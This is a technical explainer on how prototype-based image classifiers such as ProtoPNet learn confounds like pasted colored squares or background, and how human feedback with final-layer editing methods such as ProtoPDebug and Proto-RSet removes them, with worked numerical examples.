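# Using human feedback on prototypes to remove confounds from prototype networks

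## How a prototype network comes to rely on a confound

A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of its training images, called prototypes. When a patch of a new photograph closely resembles a stored woodpecker head, the score for that woodpecker species rises, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. These comparisons also explain the prediction. A person, whether a radiologist or a programmer, can look at each prototype, the training image it came from and the spot in the new image that matched it, and judge whether the match makes sense.

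Training images often contain a confound, which is a feature that goes with the label but is not what the label is about, such as a hospital marking on the X-rays of sicker patients or open sea behind nearly every photograph of one bird species. Confounds are also called "artifacts", "shortcuts" or "biases", and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) says this varied terminology makes related research hard to find. A network that relies on a confound scores well on images gathered in the same way as its training set and does worse on others. In a prototype network, the confound can become a prototype, which a person can see and mark as a mistake. Whether the corrected network then stops using the confound depends on how it computes its scores and how it obtained its prototypes.

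### From image to class score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the original design, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet works in three stages.

The backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes, roughly, one patch of the image.

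Next the network scores each prototype against the grid. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the cells, so the network can measure the distance d between the prototype and each of the 49 cells. It converts each distance into a similarity score, the activation:

activation = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The activation is high when the two vectors nearly coincide and drops quickly as they move apart. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, while squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 score 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, so the result measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the image. The activation map that people inspect is the full set of 49 values, enlarged to the size of the image and drawn as a heatmap.

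The final layer multiplies each prototype's activation by a weight and adds up the products for each class. A softmax function then converts the class totals into probabilities. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing, and both scores contributed to the total for the species. With ten prototypes per class, the bird model bases every prediction on 2,000 activations, which are the final layer's only input.

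Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, using the usual classification loss (cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong answers) and two other terms. The cluster loss falls when every training image has some part close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation loss falls when the parts of every training image stay far from the prototypes of other classes. During this phase, the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a training image from its class, so that a person has an actual patch to look at. The last step trains only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes toward zero.

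### Why training favors a confound

The labels apply to whole images, and the losses depend only on distances and class names, so nothing in this procedure refers to the birds themselves. Suppose that every training image of the Crested Auklet contains a small blue square and that no other image does.

A prototype for the square brings the cluster loss of that class almost to zero, because the square looks the same in every image, whereas wings change with pose, light and camera angle. The separation loss is also low because no image of another species has a part resembling the square, and the cross-entropy is low because the square identifies the class perfectly. A wing prototype can also reduce these losses, but not as much. Projection then finds a copy of the square among the training images of the class and fixes the square prototype to it.

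In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to classify five bird species. They pasted colored squares at random positions in the training images of three species, using a different color for each, and left the test images unaltered. They trained a second ProtoPNet on the same photographs without squares. After 15 epochs (passes through the training data), both networks classified their training images almost perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal a problem. On the test images, the network trained with squares did far worse than the other.

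Each species in the experiment had two prototypes. For one of the marked species, both prototypes learned the square, because ProtoPNet's loss has no term that rewards distinct prototypes within a class. When Bontempelli and colleagues added such a term, one prototype still activated on the square and the other captured nothing useful. Once the square separates the class from the rest, little error remains for a second prototype to reduce, so training does little to push that prototype toward the wing.

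Projection made the problem worse by drawing prototypes closer to the confounds. The effect was so strong that the researchers switched projection off in their experiments to avoid handicapping the ordinary ProtoPNet in the comparison. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct and confident prediction unchanged as long as it moves the prototypes only slightly, but this holds whether the prediction relies on a confound, such as a blue square, or a relevant feature, such as a wing.

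### An invented example

In this example, the Crested Auklet class has two prototypes, one for the wing and one for the blue square, each with a weight of 1. The wing of a new auklet typically lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the wing prototype, which gives an activation of 2.4. The square varies much less, so its squared distance is 0.001 and its activation is 6.8. If an image has no good match for a prototype, the activation is 0.7. A rival class, the Laysan Albatross, has its own prototypes, and the table gives only their total. For simplicity, each prototype has zero weight for classes other than its own.

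| Image | Wing | Blue square | Auklet total | Albatross total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet with square (as in training) | 2.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | Auklet |
| Albatross with square | 0.7 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 4.8 | Auklet (wrong) |
| Auklet without square | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | Albatross (wrong) |

The network misclassifies the albatross image even though the albatross prototypes match it well and the auklet wing prototype barely matches it. It also misclassifies the unmarked auklet image, by a small margin, because the auklet class never needed more than a mediocre wing prototype during training.

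Both weights are equal here, so the square's advantage comes entirely from the activation formula. The logarithm gives especially high activations to near-exact matches, and an artificial mark varies far less between images than an animal does. The last step of training can widen the gap by increasing the weight between the square and the auklet class, since the penalty in that step applies only to weights between prototypes and other classes.

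### Confounds that fit in a patch and confounds that do not

A colored square is a convenient test case because the experimenter knows where it is. Many real confounds are also confined to one part of the image. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, which patients receive as treatment after the diagnosis. Printed text on X-rays is another example. Bontempelli and colleagues found prototypes for sky and for branches in unaltered bird photographs.

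Chen and colleagues had already noticed background prototypes, and they gave a rule for pruning them automatically. If the training patches nearest to a prototype come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually shows background and can be pruned. The rule works for background that is useless to the classifier. It is likely to miss a confound, whose nearest patches come mostly from one class because it correlates with the label. The network's statistics alone don't distinguish a predictive confound from a predictive wing, so someone who knows what a bird is has to do it.

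Other confounds affect the whole image and have no outline. One hospital's scanner may produce higher contrast than another's, or one source of images may have compressed its files and lost sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a test for such confounds in collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays, using "shortcut detectives", classifiers that each respond to one kind of confound. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images better than chance, the corresponding confound is present. The test showed both sharpness and contrast confounds in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found classifiers that relied on confounds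 and failed at new hospitals.

Only local confounds are easy to see in a prototype. If a prototype activates on a pen mark, its patch shows the mark. But the patch of a prototype that responds to sharpness shows a sharp piece of lung, and the activation map covers the lung, where a radiologist would want it. The underlying problem, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) explain in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, is that a match between a patch and a prototype does not reveal whether shape, color or texture produced it. They add that a rectangular patch usually contains several visual concepts at once, so people can see the one they expect.

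Even a local confound can escape notice, because ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing only the few prototypes with the highest activation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a small penguin example in which less active prototypes that are not shown are also needed to justify the decision. A confounded prototype could be among them.

### Where a correction can act

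Once a person has found a confound, there are four places to intervene: the final layer, the prototypes, the backbone and the training data.

At the final layer, the correction sets the confounded prototype's weight to zero and readjusts the other weights. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) do this within seconds in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, because they leave the backbone and the prototypes unchanged. When they removed one prototype from a bird model, the weight on another, fairly different prototype roughly doubled. This is the desired result if that other prototype shows a beak, but the removal achieves little if it also responds to the confound.

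A correction can also move the prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues retrain the network with a penalty on any prototype that comes close to a forbidden patch, an image region a person has marked as a confound. They freeze the pretrained layers of the backbone so that retraining changes the prototypes. The feature grid can therefore still contain information about the square, but the penalty keeps the prototypes away from it.

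A deeper fix is to change the backbone, which aims to remove the confound from the feature grid itself. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) attempts this for texture. During training, the method applies one of four treatments to each image at random: blur, speckle noise, a color shift or no change. A small auxiliary classifier predicts from the features which treatment was applied. A gradient reversal layer between the backbone and this classifier passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so the backbone learns features from which the classifier cannot identify the treatment. This method suits diffuse confounds because nobody has to draw a box around them. But the designer has to name the confounding property in advance, and a person looking at prototypes may never have noticed it.

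The most direct remedy is to change the training data. Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to a box around the bird, which removed much of the sea and sky before training. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks, which trace the outline of the object, to keep prototypes on it. Its model relied less on the background than the models it was compared with, although poor masks limited its performance. Neither masks nor boxes remove a confound that lies on the object, such as a pen mark across a lesion, or one that covers the whole image.

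People give feedback on prototypes based on what the prototypes display, whichever of these places the correction then changes. All such methods therefore raise the question of whether removing the prototype that shows a confound also stops the model from using that confound.

Removing one prototype that matches a confound may not end the network's dependence on it. The final layer receives only prototype activations, so a confound can influence the output only if some prototype responds to it, as Bontempelli and colleagues point out. The dependence is gone once no prototype responds, whatever the backbone still encodes, but removing one prototype may leave others that do. A second prototype of the same class may match the same confounding square. If a prototype displays a wing, part of its activation may come from the sharpness of the image or from a square next to the wing, since stacked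 convolutions let each grid cell depend on pixels well outside its own patch. Retraining with the same images and losses also leaves the square as the easiest thing for a remaining prototype to match.

The backbone may still encode the confound after a prototype has been corrected. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested whether audio classifiers that learn from a handful of examples rely on background sounds. Some of these classifiers also use prototypes, though of whole recordings. Relying on the background lowered accuracy even when the classifier used only the output of the first convolutional layer, and the drop was larger at the end of the network. This does not establish that image backbones behave the same way, but it makes it risky to assume that a confound is confined to the prototype where it was noticed. To check whether the corrected network still depends on the confound, one has to test it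 on images in which the confound is absent or no longer goes with the label.

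## Finding and marking the confounded prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues made prototype inspection a fixed procedure in ProtoPDebug, their method for retraining a ProtoPNet with forbidden patches.

### Inspecting one prototype at a time

For each prototype, ProtoPDebug finds the training images that activate the prototype most, five for birds and ten for chest X-rays, and overlays the activation map on each. A person then decides whether the highlighted part of each image is object or background. Several images are needed because a prototype that matches a head in one photograph may match a branch in another. In these experiments, projection was turned off, so prototypes weren't tied to specific training patches and their strongest matches were the only evidence of what they represented.

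This selection can miss confounded prototypes. A prototype may activate strongly on a wing in its top five images and moderately on the sky in hundreds of others. It then looks unconfounded, although the moderate activations also contribute to the class scores.

When the person marks a highlighted part as a confound, the program cuts it out of the image, runs the cut-out through the backbone and adds the result to a list of forbidden patches. Bontempelli and colleagues define the cut-out as the box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation, or several boxes if the activation falls in separate areas. For the patches they showed to participants in their bird study, they instead kept the 5% of pixels with the highest activation and discarded areas smaller than 200 pixels.

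The two rules can produce very different patches. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square. A box containing 95% of the activation could cover almost the whole photograph, because ProtoPNet's activation never quite reaches zero. For example, if a blue square scores 6.8 in one of the 49 grid cells and every other cell scores 0.7, the square's cell has only 17% of the total activation. Isolating the square therefore requires the top 5% rule.

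The person also chooses whether to forbid the patch for one class or for all of them. A colored square or a hospital marking is irrelevant to every class, so it makes sense to forbid it everywhere. But snow, in an example from Bontempelli and colleagues, is good evidence for the class "winter" and irrelevant to the class "wolf". If a patch is forbidden for only one class, the prototypes of other classes can still match it. Forbidding it for all classes prevents this but makes a mistake more harmful, for instance when the cut-out includes the edge of a wing.

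People can also mark good prototypes, and ProtoPDebug keeps their cut-outs on a second list, for parts the network should remember. The researchers didn't use this list for birds, but they did for X-rays, where confounds were so common that the network had trouble finding anything else. After each inspection, the network trains again with the updated lists. Retraining can bring up new confounds, so the person inspects the prototypes again, and the procedure ends when they find none.

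### Ten judges per bird patch

Bontempelli and colleagues tested the procedure on natural confounds such as sky, sea and branches. To find species for which the background mattered, they trained one ProtoPNet on whole photographs and another on the birds alone, then tested both on photographs with the backgrounds swapped between species. They picked the 20 species with the largest performance gap between the two networks and collected feedback for the five worst.

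For each round, the researchers recruited ten new participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. All were lay people and native English speakers. Each question showed one highlighted patch and asked whether it covered some part of the bird or exclusively ("or very nearly so") the background. They treated a patch as a confound if at least eight of the ten participants chose background. The table shows how many patches reached eight votes for either answer.

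| Verdict of the ten participants | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shows background | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Patch shows part of the bird | 73 | 63 | 73 |
| Fewer than eight votes for either | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| All patches judged | 97 | 74 | 78 |

Participants took an average of six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time, so the task was evidently easy. But they could have agreed on wrong answers, and the payment scheme gave unsure participants a reason to guess what the others would say. The researchers drew five images at random and paid a bonus to participants whose answers matched those of at least 80% of the others on all five.

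Requiring eight votes prevents false alarms better than it prevents missed confounds. If each participant independently misjudges one patch in ten, the group will almost never flag a bird patch but will miss about 7% of the background patches. If each participant misjudges three in ten, the group will miss 62% of the background patches.

Three patches still showed background in the last round, even though the procedure had accepted every prototype by then. It accepts a prototype when participants flag nothing in the image that activates it most, so the three patches must have come from images with lower activation. A prototype can therefore be accepted even when some of its strong matches are background.

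Judging patches also takes a long time for large networks. For five species with two prototypes each, ten people each judged 249 patches, which takes about four hours in total at six seconds per patch. At the same rate, a network with 200 species and ten prototypes per species would take about 830 hours, or 83 hours with one judge per patch.

### Why participants removed 81 prototypes when 27 were clearly confounded

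Donnelly and colleagues ran a larger test with Proto-RSet, their tool that lets users remove prototypes and see the adjusted model within seconds. They pasted a square into every training image of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different color for each species. From the networks they trained on these images, they chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, because a large gap suggested that the network relied heavily on the squares.

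This network had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers judged 27 of them to be clearly confounded. They counted a prototype only if the box around its highlighted area focused entirely on a square and the three training patches most similar to the prototype were also squares.

Fifty-one people from Prolific completed the task, which was to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colored square, as quickly as possible. The researchers rejected 20 submissions. The other 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes, with a standard deviation of 44.6, and took an average of 33.6 minutes. Only 27 prototypes were confounded, so participants removed an average of at least 53.8 others. This may be partly because they worked quickly, averaging 1.3 seconds for each of the 1,509 prototypes.

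The strict definition explains part of the gap. Donnelly and colleagues re-examined the feedback of one participant who had found all 27, counting a prototype as confounded if a square covered most of its box. By this looser standard, the participant had overlooked seven more, so the network contained at least 34 confounded prototypes. The participant had also wrongly removed some prototypes that did not focus on a square at all, which the researchers mark as false positives. They give no such breakdown for the other participants, so it is unclear how many of the average 80.8 removals were justified.

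The rule for rejecting submissions fails to catch many errors of both kinds. It excluded people who found two or fewer of the 27, so someone could miss 24 and stay in the study. It also excluded people who removed more than two prototypes taken from images without a square. But every training image of the 100 marked species had a square somewhere, so participants could remove any number of good wing or head prototypes from those species without breaking the rule.

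The payment also encouraged participants to remove a prototype when in doubt. They could earn a $10 bonus by finding all the errors within 30 minutes, and there was no penalty for extra removals among the marked species. Four people received the bonus.

The average also doesn't describe lay people in general, because it leaves out the 39% of participants whose submissions the researchers rejected. The researchers could screen participants this way only because they had planted the squares and knew the correct answers. A hospital looking for unknown confounds in its own images couldn't do this. It could have participants vote, as in the smaller bird study, where one careless participant had little influence. In the Proto-RSet study, each participant edited a separate copy of the model, so every mistake directly affected that copy.

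### Yes or no, a rating, or a drawn mask

Both bird studies asked yes-or-no questions. Answering takes seconds and requires no training, but the answer in borderline cases depends on how the question is worded. In the ProtoPDebug study, a patch that was mostly sky with a wingtip in one corner could get the same answer as a patch filled by the wing.

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate prototypes on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters first chose a score based on how much of the highlighted area overlapped with the bird. They could then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each combination of prototype and image, and the researchers averaged their scores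 to get 700 ratings.

Li and colleagues report that ratings worked better for them than yes-or-no answers or side-by-side comparisons. Raters may use a five-point scale differently, so the researchers relied on explicit scoring rules to keep the ratings consistent. The finer scale also suited training a reward model to predict how people would rank prototypes. But each rating covers a single image, so a prototype that highlights the head in one photograph and the wing in another can score well both times despite having no consistent meaning.

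*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) offers a question better suited to that problem. Users say whether a prototype is inconsistent and, if it is, sort its patches into two groups that each show one concept.

Drawing a mask takes more work than forbidding a patch, and it doesn't require looking at prototypes. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), radiologists marked the medically relevant regions on some of the training mammograms, and training penalized prototypes for activating elsewhere. Because a mask rules out everything outside the marked region, it also covers confounds there that nobody has noticed, which a forbidden patch does not.

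The drawback is that a mask applies to only one image. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that a cut-out of a blue square is valid for every image with such a square, while a mask has to be redrawn each time the square moves. In their test with colored squares, three cut-outs worked better than masks on all the training images. But identical squares are an ideal case for cut-outs. Sky changes with weather and light, so a cut-out of sky from one image may not resemble the sky in another.

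If a data set already has outlines of the objects, a program can do some of the sorting without taking any human time. *But that's not why* (2022) separates prototypes whose activation overlaps with the depicted object from those with no overlap, and reports between 38 and 77 without overlap after the first round of revision. Like the yes-or-no question about birds, though, this method fails to flag a background prototype if the highlighted area touches the bird.

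### Where the judgments go wrong

A yes-or-no form has no correct answer for a prototype that mixes object and background. Elhadri and colleagues note that both ProtoPDebug and the rating method depend on each prototype representing one concept. If a person accepts a mixed prototype, the background part stays in use. If they forbid it, the cut-out includes some of the bird, so retraining pushes prototypes away from a feature they should match. The ProtoPDebug question is worded cautiously to avoid the second error, but this allows the first.

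The activation map can also highlight the wrong place, since each grid cell depends on pixels outside its own patch. Every participant sees the same misleading map, so they may all agree and still give the wrong feedback. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests for this by altering the background and measuring whether the prototype's activation changes. A large change means the activation depends on pixels the map did not highlight. Running such a test before the inspection would show which maps people can judge by eye.

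Some confounds are plainly visible but take expertise to recognize. Bontempelli and colleagues marked the confounds in the chest X-rays in their own laboratory, citing the high agreement in the bird study as the reason. That agreement shows how easily people can tell a bird from its surroundings, which has little bearing on X-rays. They marked only obvious confounds, such as areas outside the body or on the arms and elbows, and acknowledge that a specialist could say which parts of the lungs matter. Donnelly and colleagues also judged the prototypes of a skin-lesion network themselves. They found that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and they describe the result as non-expert refinement.

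Raters who lack expertise can also make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues point out that a network may use texture or contrast in ways that look odd to a person but help it predict. Raters who penalize whatever they do not understand will remove useful prototypes along with confounded ones.

Bontempelli and colleagues warn that annotators could also corrupt a model by deliberately giving false feedback, and they recommend restricting access to trusted people. Under their voting rule, eight of the ten participants would have to collude to get a good patch forbidden, but three can protect a confound by calling it part of the bird.

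### What clinicians have judged so far

A search of preprints found no study in which clinicians marked a network's prototypes as confounded. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggested that doctors supervise the learning of prototypes for cancerous growth, and gave printed text in medical images as an example of an invalid prototype.

In the mammography work, radiologists marked regions of images. For *This actually looks like that* (2024), an ophthalmologist marked drusen, small deposits under the retina, in 40 test images. Among the five regions that best matched each disease prototype, an average of 84% contained drusen. A similar comparison could reveal confounded prototypes, but here the annotations were used to evaluate the network, not to correct it. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that radiologists were satisfied with how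 interpretable ProtoPNet was when it classified breast masses, but this does not show that they would notice a confound in an explanation.

Most people who have marked prototypes in user studies were lay participants or, in the six sessions of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students in computer science. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the general shortage of expert evaluation to its cost. For mammography, the workload could be considerable. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) found that most of the prototypes in the three networks it examined did not correspond to a region of interest. A radiologist would have to decide whether each of those prototypes showed a confound, harmless background or a real sign of disease that the annotations had missed.

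## Removing marked prototypes by editing the final layer

The quickest way to correct a prototype that someone has marked as confounded is to stop counting it in the final layer. The simplest method sets a few weights to zero, and the most elaborate one chooses from a large set of final layers computed in advance. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the other weights, which determine whether the network then relies on a real feature, such as a wing, or on another prototype that shows the same confounding square.

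### Setting the weights to zero

In the original ProtoPNet, every prototype has a weight for every class, so removing one from a model of 200 bird species means zeroing 200 weights. Zeroing only the weight for the prototype's own class may not be enough, because softmax depends only on the differences between class totals. A square that lowers the totals of the other 199 species by 0.5 per unit of activation raises the auklet's probability as much as one that raises the auklet's total by the same amount. Training pushes these negative weights toward zero, but some may remain.

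Zeroing a marked prototype's weight takes almost no time, but it removes evidence without replacing it. The table shows the auklet total in the invented example before the correction, after zeroing the square's weight, and after also raising the wing's weight from 1 to 1.5.

| Image | Auklet total before | Square zeroed | Square zeroed, wing at 1.5 | Albatross total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet with square | 9.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
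| Albatross with square | 7.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 4.8 |
| Auklet without square | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Setting the square's weight to zero corrects the albatross but leaves both auklets misclassified, including the marked one, which the network previously classified correctly. The wing's weight of 1 was enough only while the square contributed most of the score. Raising the wing's weight to 1.5 lets the network classify all three images correctly.

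Zeroing the weights of marked prototypes can have little effect on accuracy on real photographs. *But that's not why* tested this on a bird model with 2,000 prototypes by removing every prototype whose patch did not touch the bird, 206 on average. Mean accuracy over ten runs fell from 77.8% to 77.0%, then rose to 77.6% after retraining the final layer, which was not significantly different from the original. The drop was small even though some of the removed prototypes had substantial weights.

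The loss may have been so small because the removed prototypes contributed little, or because others supplied the same information. Only 1,077 of the original 2,000 prototypes overlapped the bird by at least 75%, so about 700 with less overlap stayed in the model, and any of them could have responded to the background. Accuracy can't show which explanation is correct, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

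### Refitting the other weights

Adjusting the other weights is much easier than training the whole network. Chen and colleagues point out that training the final layer is a convex problem when the backbone and prototypes are fixed. In a convex problem, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

One way to refit is to set the marked prototype's weights to zero and retrain the final layer with a penalty on them. The penalty adds λ|w| to the loss for each such weight w, where λ is a number the programmer chooses. A weight will still grow back if increasing it reduces the training loss by more than λ per unit. A confound that helps predict the training labels is therefore the kind of prototype most likely to regain its weight.

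Hard removal avoids this by deleting the prototype and refitting the remaining weights. Refitting finds the lowest training loss possible without that prototype, which may still be high. Each further removal requires another round of training, and the user learns only afterward how much accuracy the model lost.

### Computing the good final layers in advance

Proto-RSet is designed to make such edits instant and to warn the user when an edit would raise the training loss too much. Donnelly and colleagues first approximate the set of all final layers whose training loss stays below a chosen limit. "RSet" stands for Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one.

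Finding the Rashomon set of an entire prototype network is not feasible, because the backbone has too many parameters and its loss is not convex. If the backbone and the prototypes are fixed, however, each training image becomes a list of activations, and the final layer is a logistic regression on those lists. Let w be the vector of its weights, ℓ(w) the training loss and w* the weights with the lowest loss. Near w*, a second-order expansion gives

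ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at the minimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. If θ is the highest acceptable loss, the good weight vectors are those that satisfy

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w*)

These vectors fill an ellipsoid centered on w*. It extends farthest in the directions where changing the weights raises the loss least. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set θ to 1.1 times the minimum loss.

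The entries of H also show how the remaining weights change after a removal. When two prototypes of the same class activate on the same training images, their entry in H is positive, and removing one tends to raise the weight of the other. The entry for two prototypes of different classes is negative, so removing one tends to lower the weights of prototypes from other classes. Images the model is unsure about contribute most to these entries.

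For 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the final layer has 400,000 weights, so H would have 160 billion entries and take up 640 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype count only toward its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and reduces H to 16 megabytes. (They give the sizes as 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, but those numbers are in bits, not bytes.) This restriction also means that a removed prototype has no negative weights left for other classes.

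To remove prototype j, the program intersects the ellipsoid with the plane w_j = 0. The intersection is another ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can remove the next prototype in the same way. The smallest increase in loss anywhere on the plane is

(w_j*)² / (2 (H⁻¹)_jj)

where (H⁻¹)_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. If this increase is larger than θ − ℓ(w*), the plane misses the ellipsoid, and the program reports that the prototype cannot go within the loss limit. Otherwise, the center of the new ellipsoid gives the refitted weights. Hard removal would find the same weights if the expansion were exact, so the main gain from Proto-RSet is that it replaces a round of training with a short calculation.

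The expansion is exact only at w*, so a final layer inside the Hessian ellipsoid may have a true loss above the limit. This is a particular concern for removals, because setting a large weight to zero is a big step away from w*. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the ellipsoid method in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, for models that add up one score per variable in a table of data. They start with the Hessian ellipsoid and enlarge it by gradient descent, penalizing sampled weight vectors whose true loss is above the limit. Donnelly and colleagues use the Hessian ellipsoid without this step. A single pass over the stored activations would be enough to check the true loss of an edited layer.

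### A worked example with two prototypes

Suppose that a model has only two prototypes, both of the same class, with these values:

- H = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]]
- w* = (1, 1)
- minimum loss = 0.80
- loss limit = 0.88, which is 1.1 times the minimum

If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the loss rises by 0.1d₁² + 0.1d₁d₂ + 0.1d₂². Setting w₁ to zero and leaving w₂ unchanged gives d₁ = −1 and d₂ = 0. The loss then rises by 0.10, to 0.90, which exceeds the limit.

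Refitting keeps d₁ at −1 and finds the best d₂. The added loss is then 0.1 − 0.1d₂ + 0.1d₂², which is lowest at d₂ = 0.5. So w₂ moves to 1.5, and the loss rises by only 0.075 to 0.875, which is within the limit. Any w₂ between 1.28 and 1.72 would keep the loss within the limit, and that interval is all that remains of the ellipsoid after the cut. If the limit were below 0.875, nothing would remain, and the program would report that the prototype cannot be removed.

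Retraining with a penalty may not fully remove the prototype. If λ is 0.05, the combined loss is lowest at w₁ = 0.67 and w₂ = 1.17, so the prototype keeps two-thirds of its weight. Holding that weight at zero would require a λ of at least 0.15.

| Edit | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Within 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Zero w₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| Retrain with a penalty of 0.05 on w₁ | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.808 | Yes |
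| Remove w₁ and refit w₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | No |

Proto-RSet can also sample alternative models. It starts at w*, picks a random direction and moves until it has used up a randomly chosen share of the allowed increase in loss. In this example, it could shift up to 0.89 from one weight to the other but add no more than 0.52 to both at once. The two prototypes partly substitute for each other, so moving weight between them raises the loss only slightly.

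### Requiring a prototype and adding new ones

A user who finds a good wing prototype may want the model to rely on it more. Proto-RSet lets the user require that the prototype's weight be at least α, which keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where w_j ≥ α. The simple removal calculation doesn't work on this partial ellipsoid, so the program applies all removals first. It then searches for the weights that meet every requirement at the lowest loss, which is a convex problem with a definite answer. If even these weights lie outside the ellipsoid, no final layer in the approximated set meets the requirements.

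In the two-prototype example, requiring w₁ to be at least 1.5 lowers w₂ to 0.75 and adds about 0.02 to the loss. The limit allows w₁ to be at most 2.03.

Donnelly and colleagues required up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes to have more than the average nonzero weight. Test accuracy changed little with Proto-RSet but fell sharply when they set the weights directly, even if they retrained the final layer afterward. In one bird model, they required a weight of at least 10 for a single prototype of the black-footed albatross, and the weights of that species' other prototypes fell substantially. Requiring a good prototype may therefore reduce the influence of an unnoticed confound, but it doesn't eliminate that influence.

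After many removals, there may be no acceptable final layer left. Proto-RSet can then add as many new candidate prototypes as the user wants. For each one, it picks a training image at random and copies the feature vector from a random cell of its grid. It then recomputes the ellipsoid with the larger set of prototypes and reapplies all the earlier feedback. This is still far quicker than retraining the network because the backbone doesn't change.

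The new candidates also need inspection, since they come from the same confounded images. In the confounded bird data, each colored square covered 4% of the image, so about one of 25 candidates drawn from marked images would come from the square. Natural backgrounds take up more space, and in the skin-lesion model 9 of 25 new candidates focused mainly on the background.

### Removing 100 prototypes at random

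To compare the methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. They spent 72 hours of processor time on each of the 18 combinations and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. Computing the ellipsoid added less than 20 minutes in every case. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes one at a time, stopping early if Proto-RSet could not remove any of the remaining ones.

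The comparison included zeroing, zeroing followed by retraining with a penalty, hard removal, and retraining with ProtoPDebug. Retraining with ProtoPDebug was so slow that the researchers ran it only for 0, 25, 75 and 100 removals.

| Method | Test accuracy | Time per removal | Weight left on removed prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Fell | Almost none | None |
| Zeroing and retraining with a penalty | Reported inconsistently | Far longer than Proto-RSet | Grew with the number of removals |
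| Hard removal | Reported inconsistently | Far longer than Proto-RSet | None, by design |
| Proto-RSet | Held steady or rose slightly | A few seconds at most | None |

The study is inconsistent about which of the simpler methods preserved accuracy. According to the main text, only hard removal did, but according to the caption of the accuracy plots, it was retraining with a penalty. Either is plausible, because hard removal finds the best final layer without the prototype, while retraining with a penalty can preserve accuracy by letting the final layer use the prototype again.

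Proto-RSet was orders of magnitude faster than every method except plain zeroing, and the removed prototypes' weights stayed at zero. With the penalty, the removed prototypes regained weight, and their total weight grew as the researchers tried to remove more of them. A user of that method could mark a square, see the removal accepted and still have a model that uses it.

The accuracy results are less informative about confounds, because the researchers chose the prototypes at random. The bird networks started with 8 to 16 prototypes per species, and removing 100 across 200 species takes an average of half a prototype from each. Most species therefore lost one prototype or none and had plenty left. Correcting a confound is harder, since it may require removing several prototypes from the same species, including the one that contributed most to that species' score.

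### Why a useful confound can look indispensable

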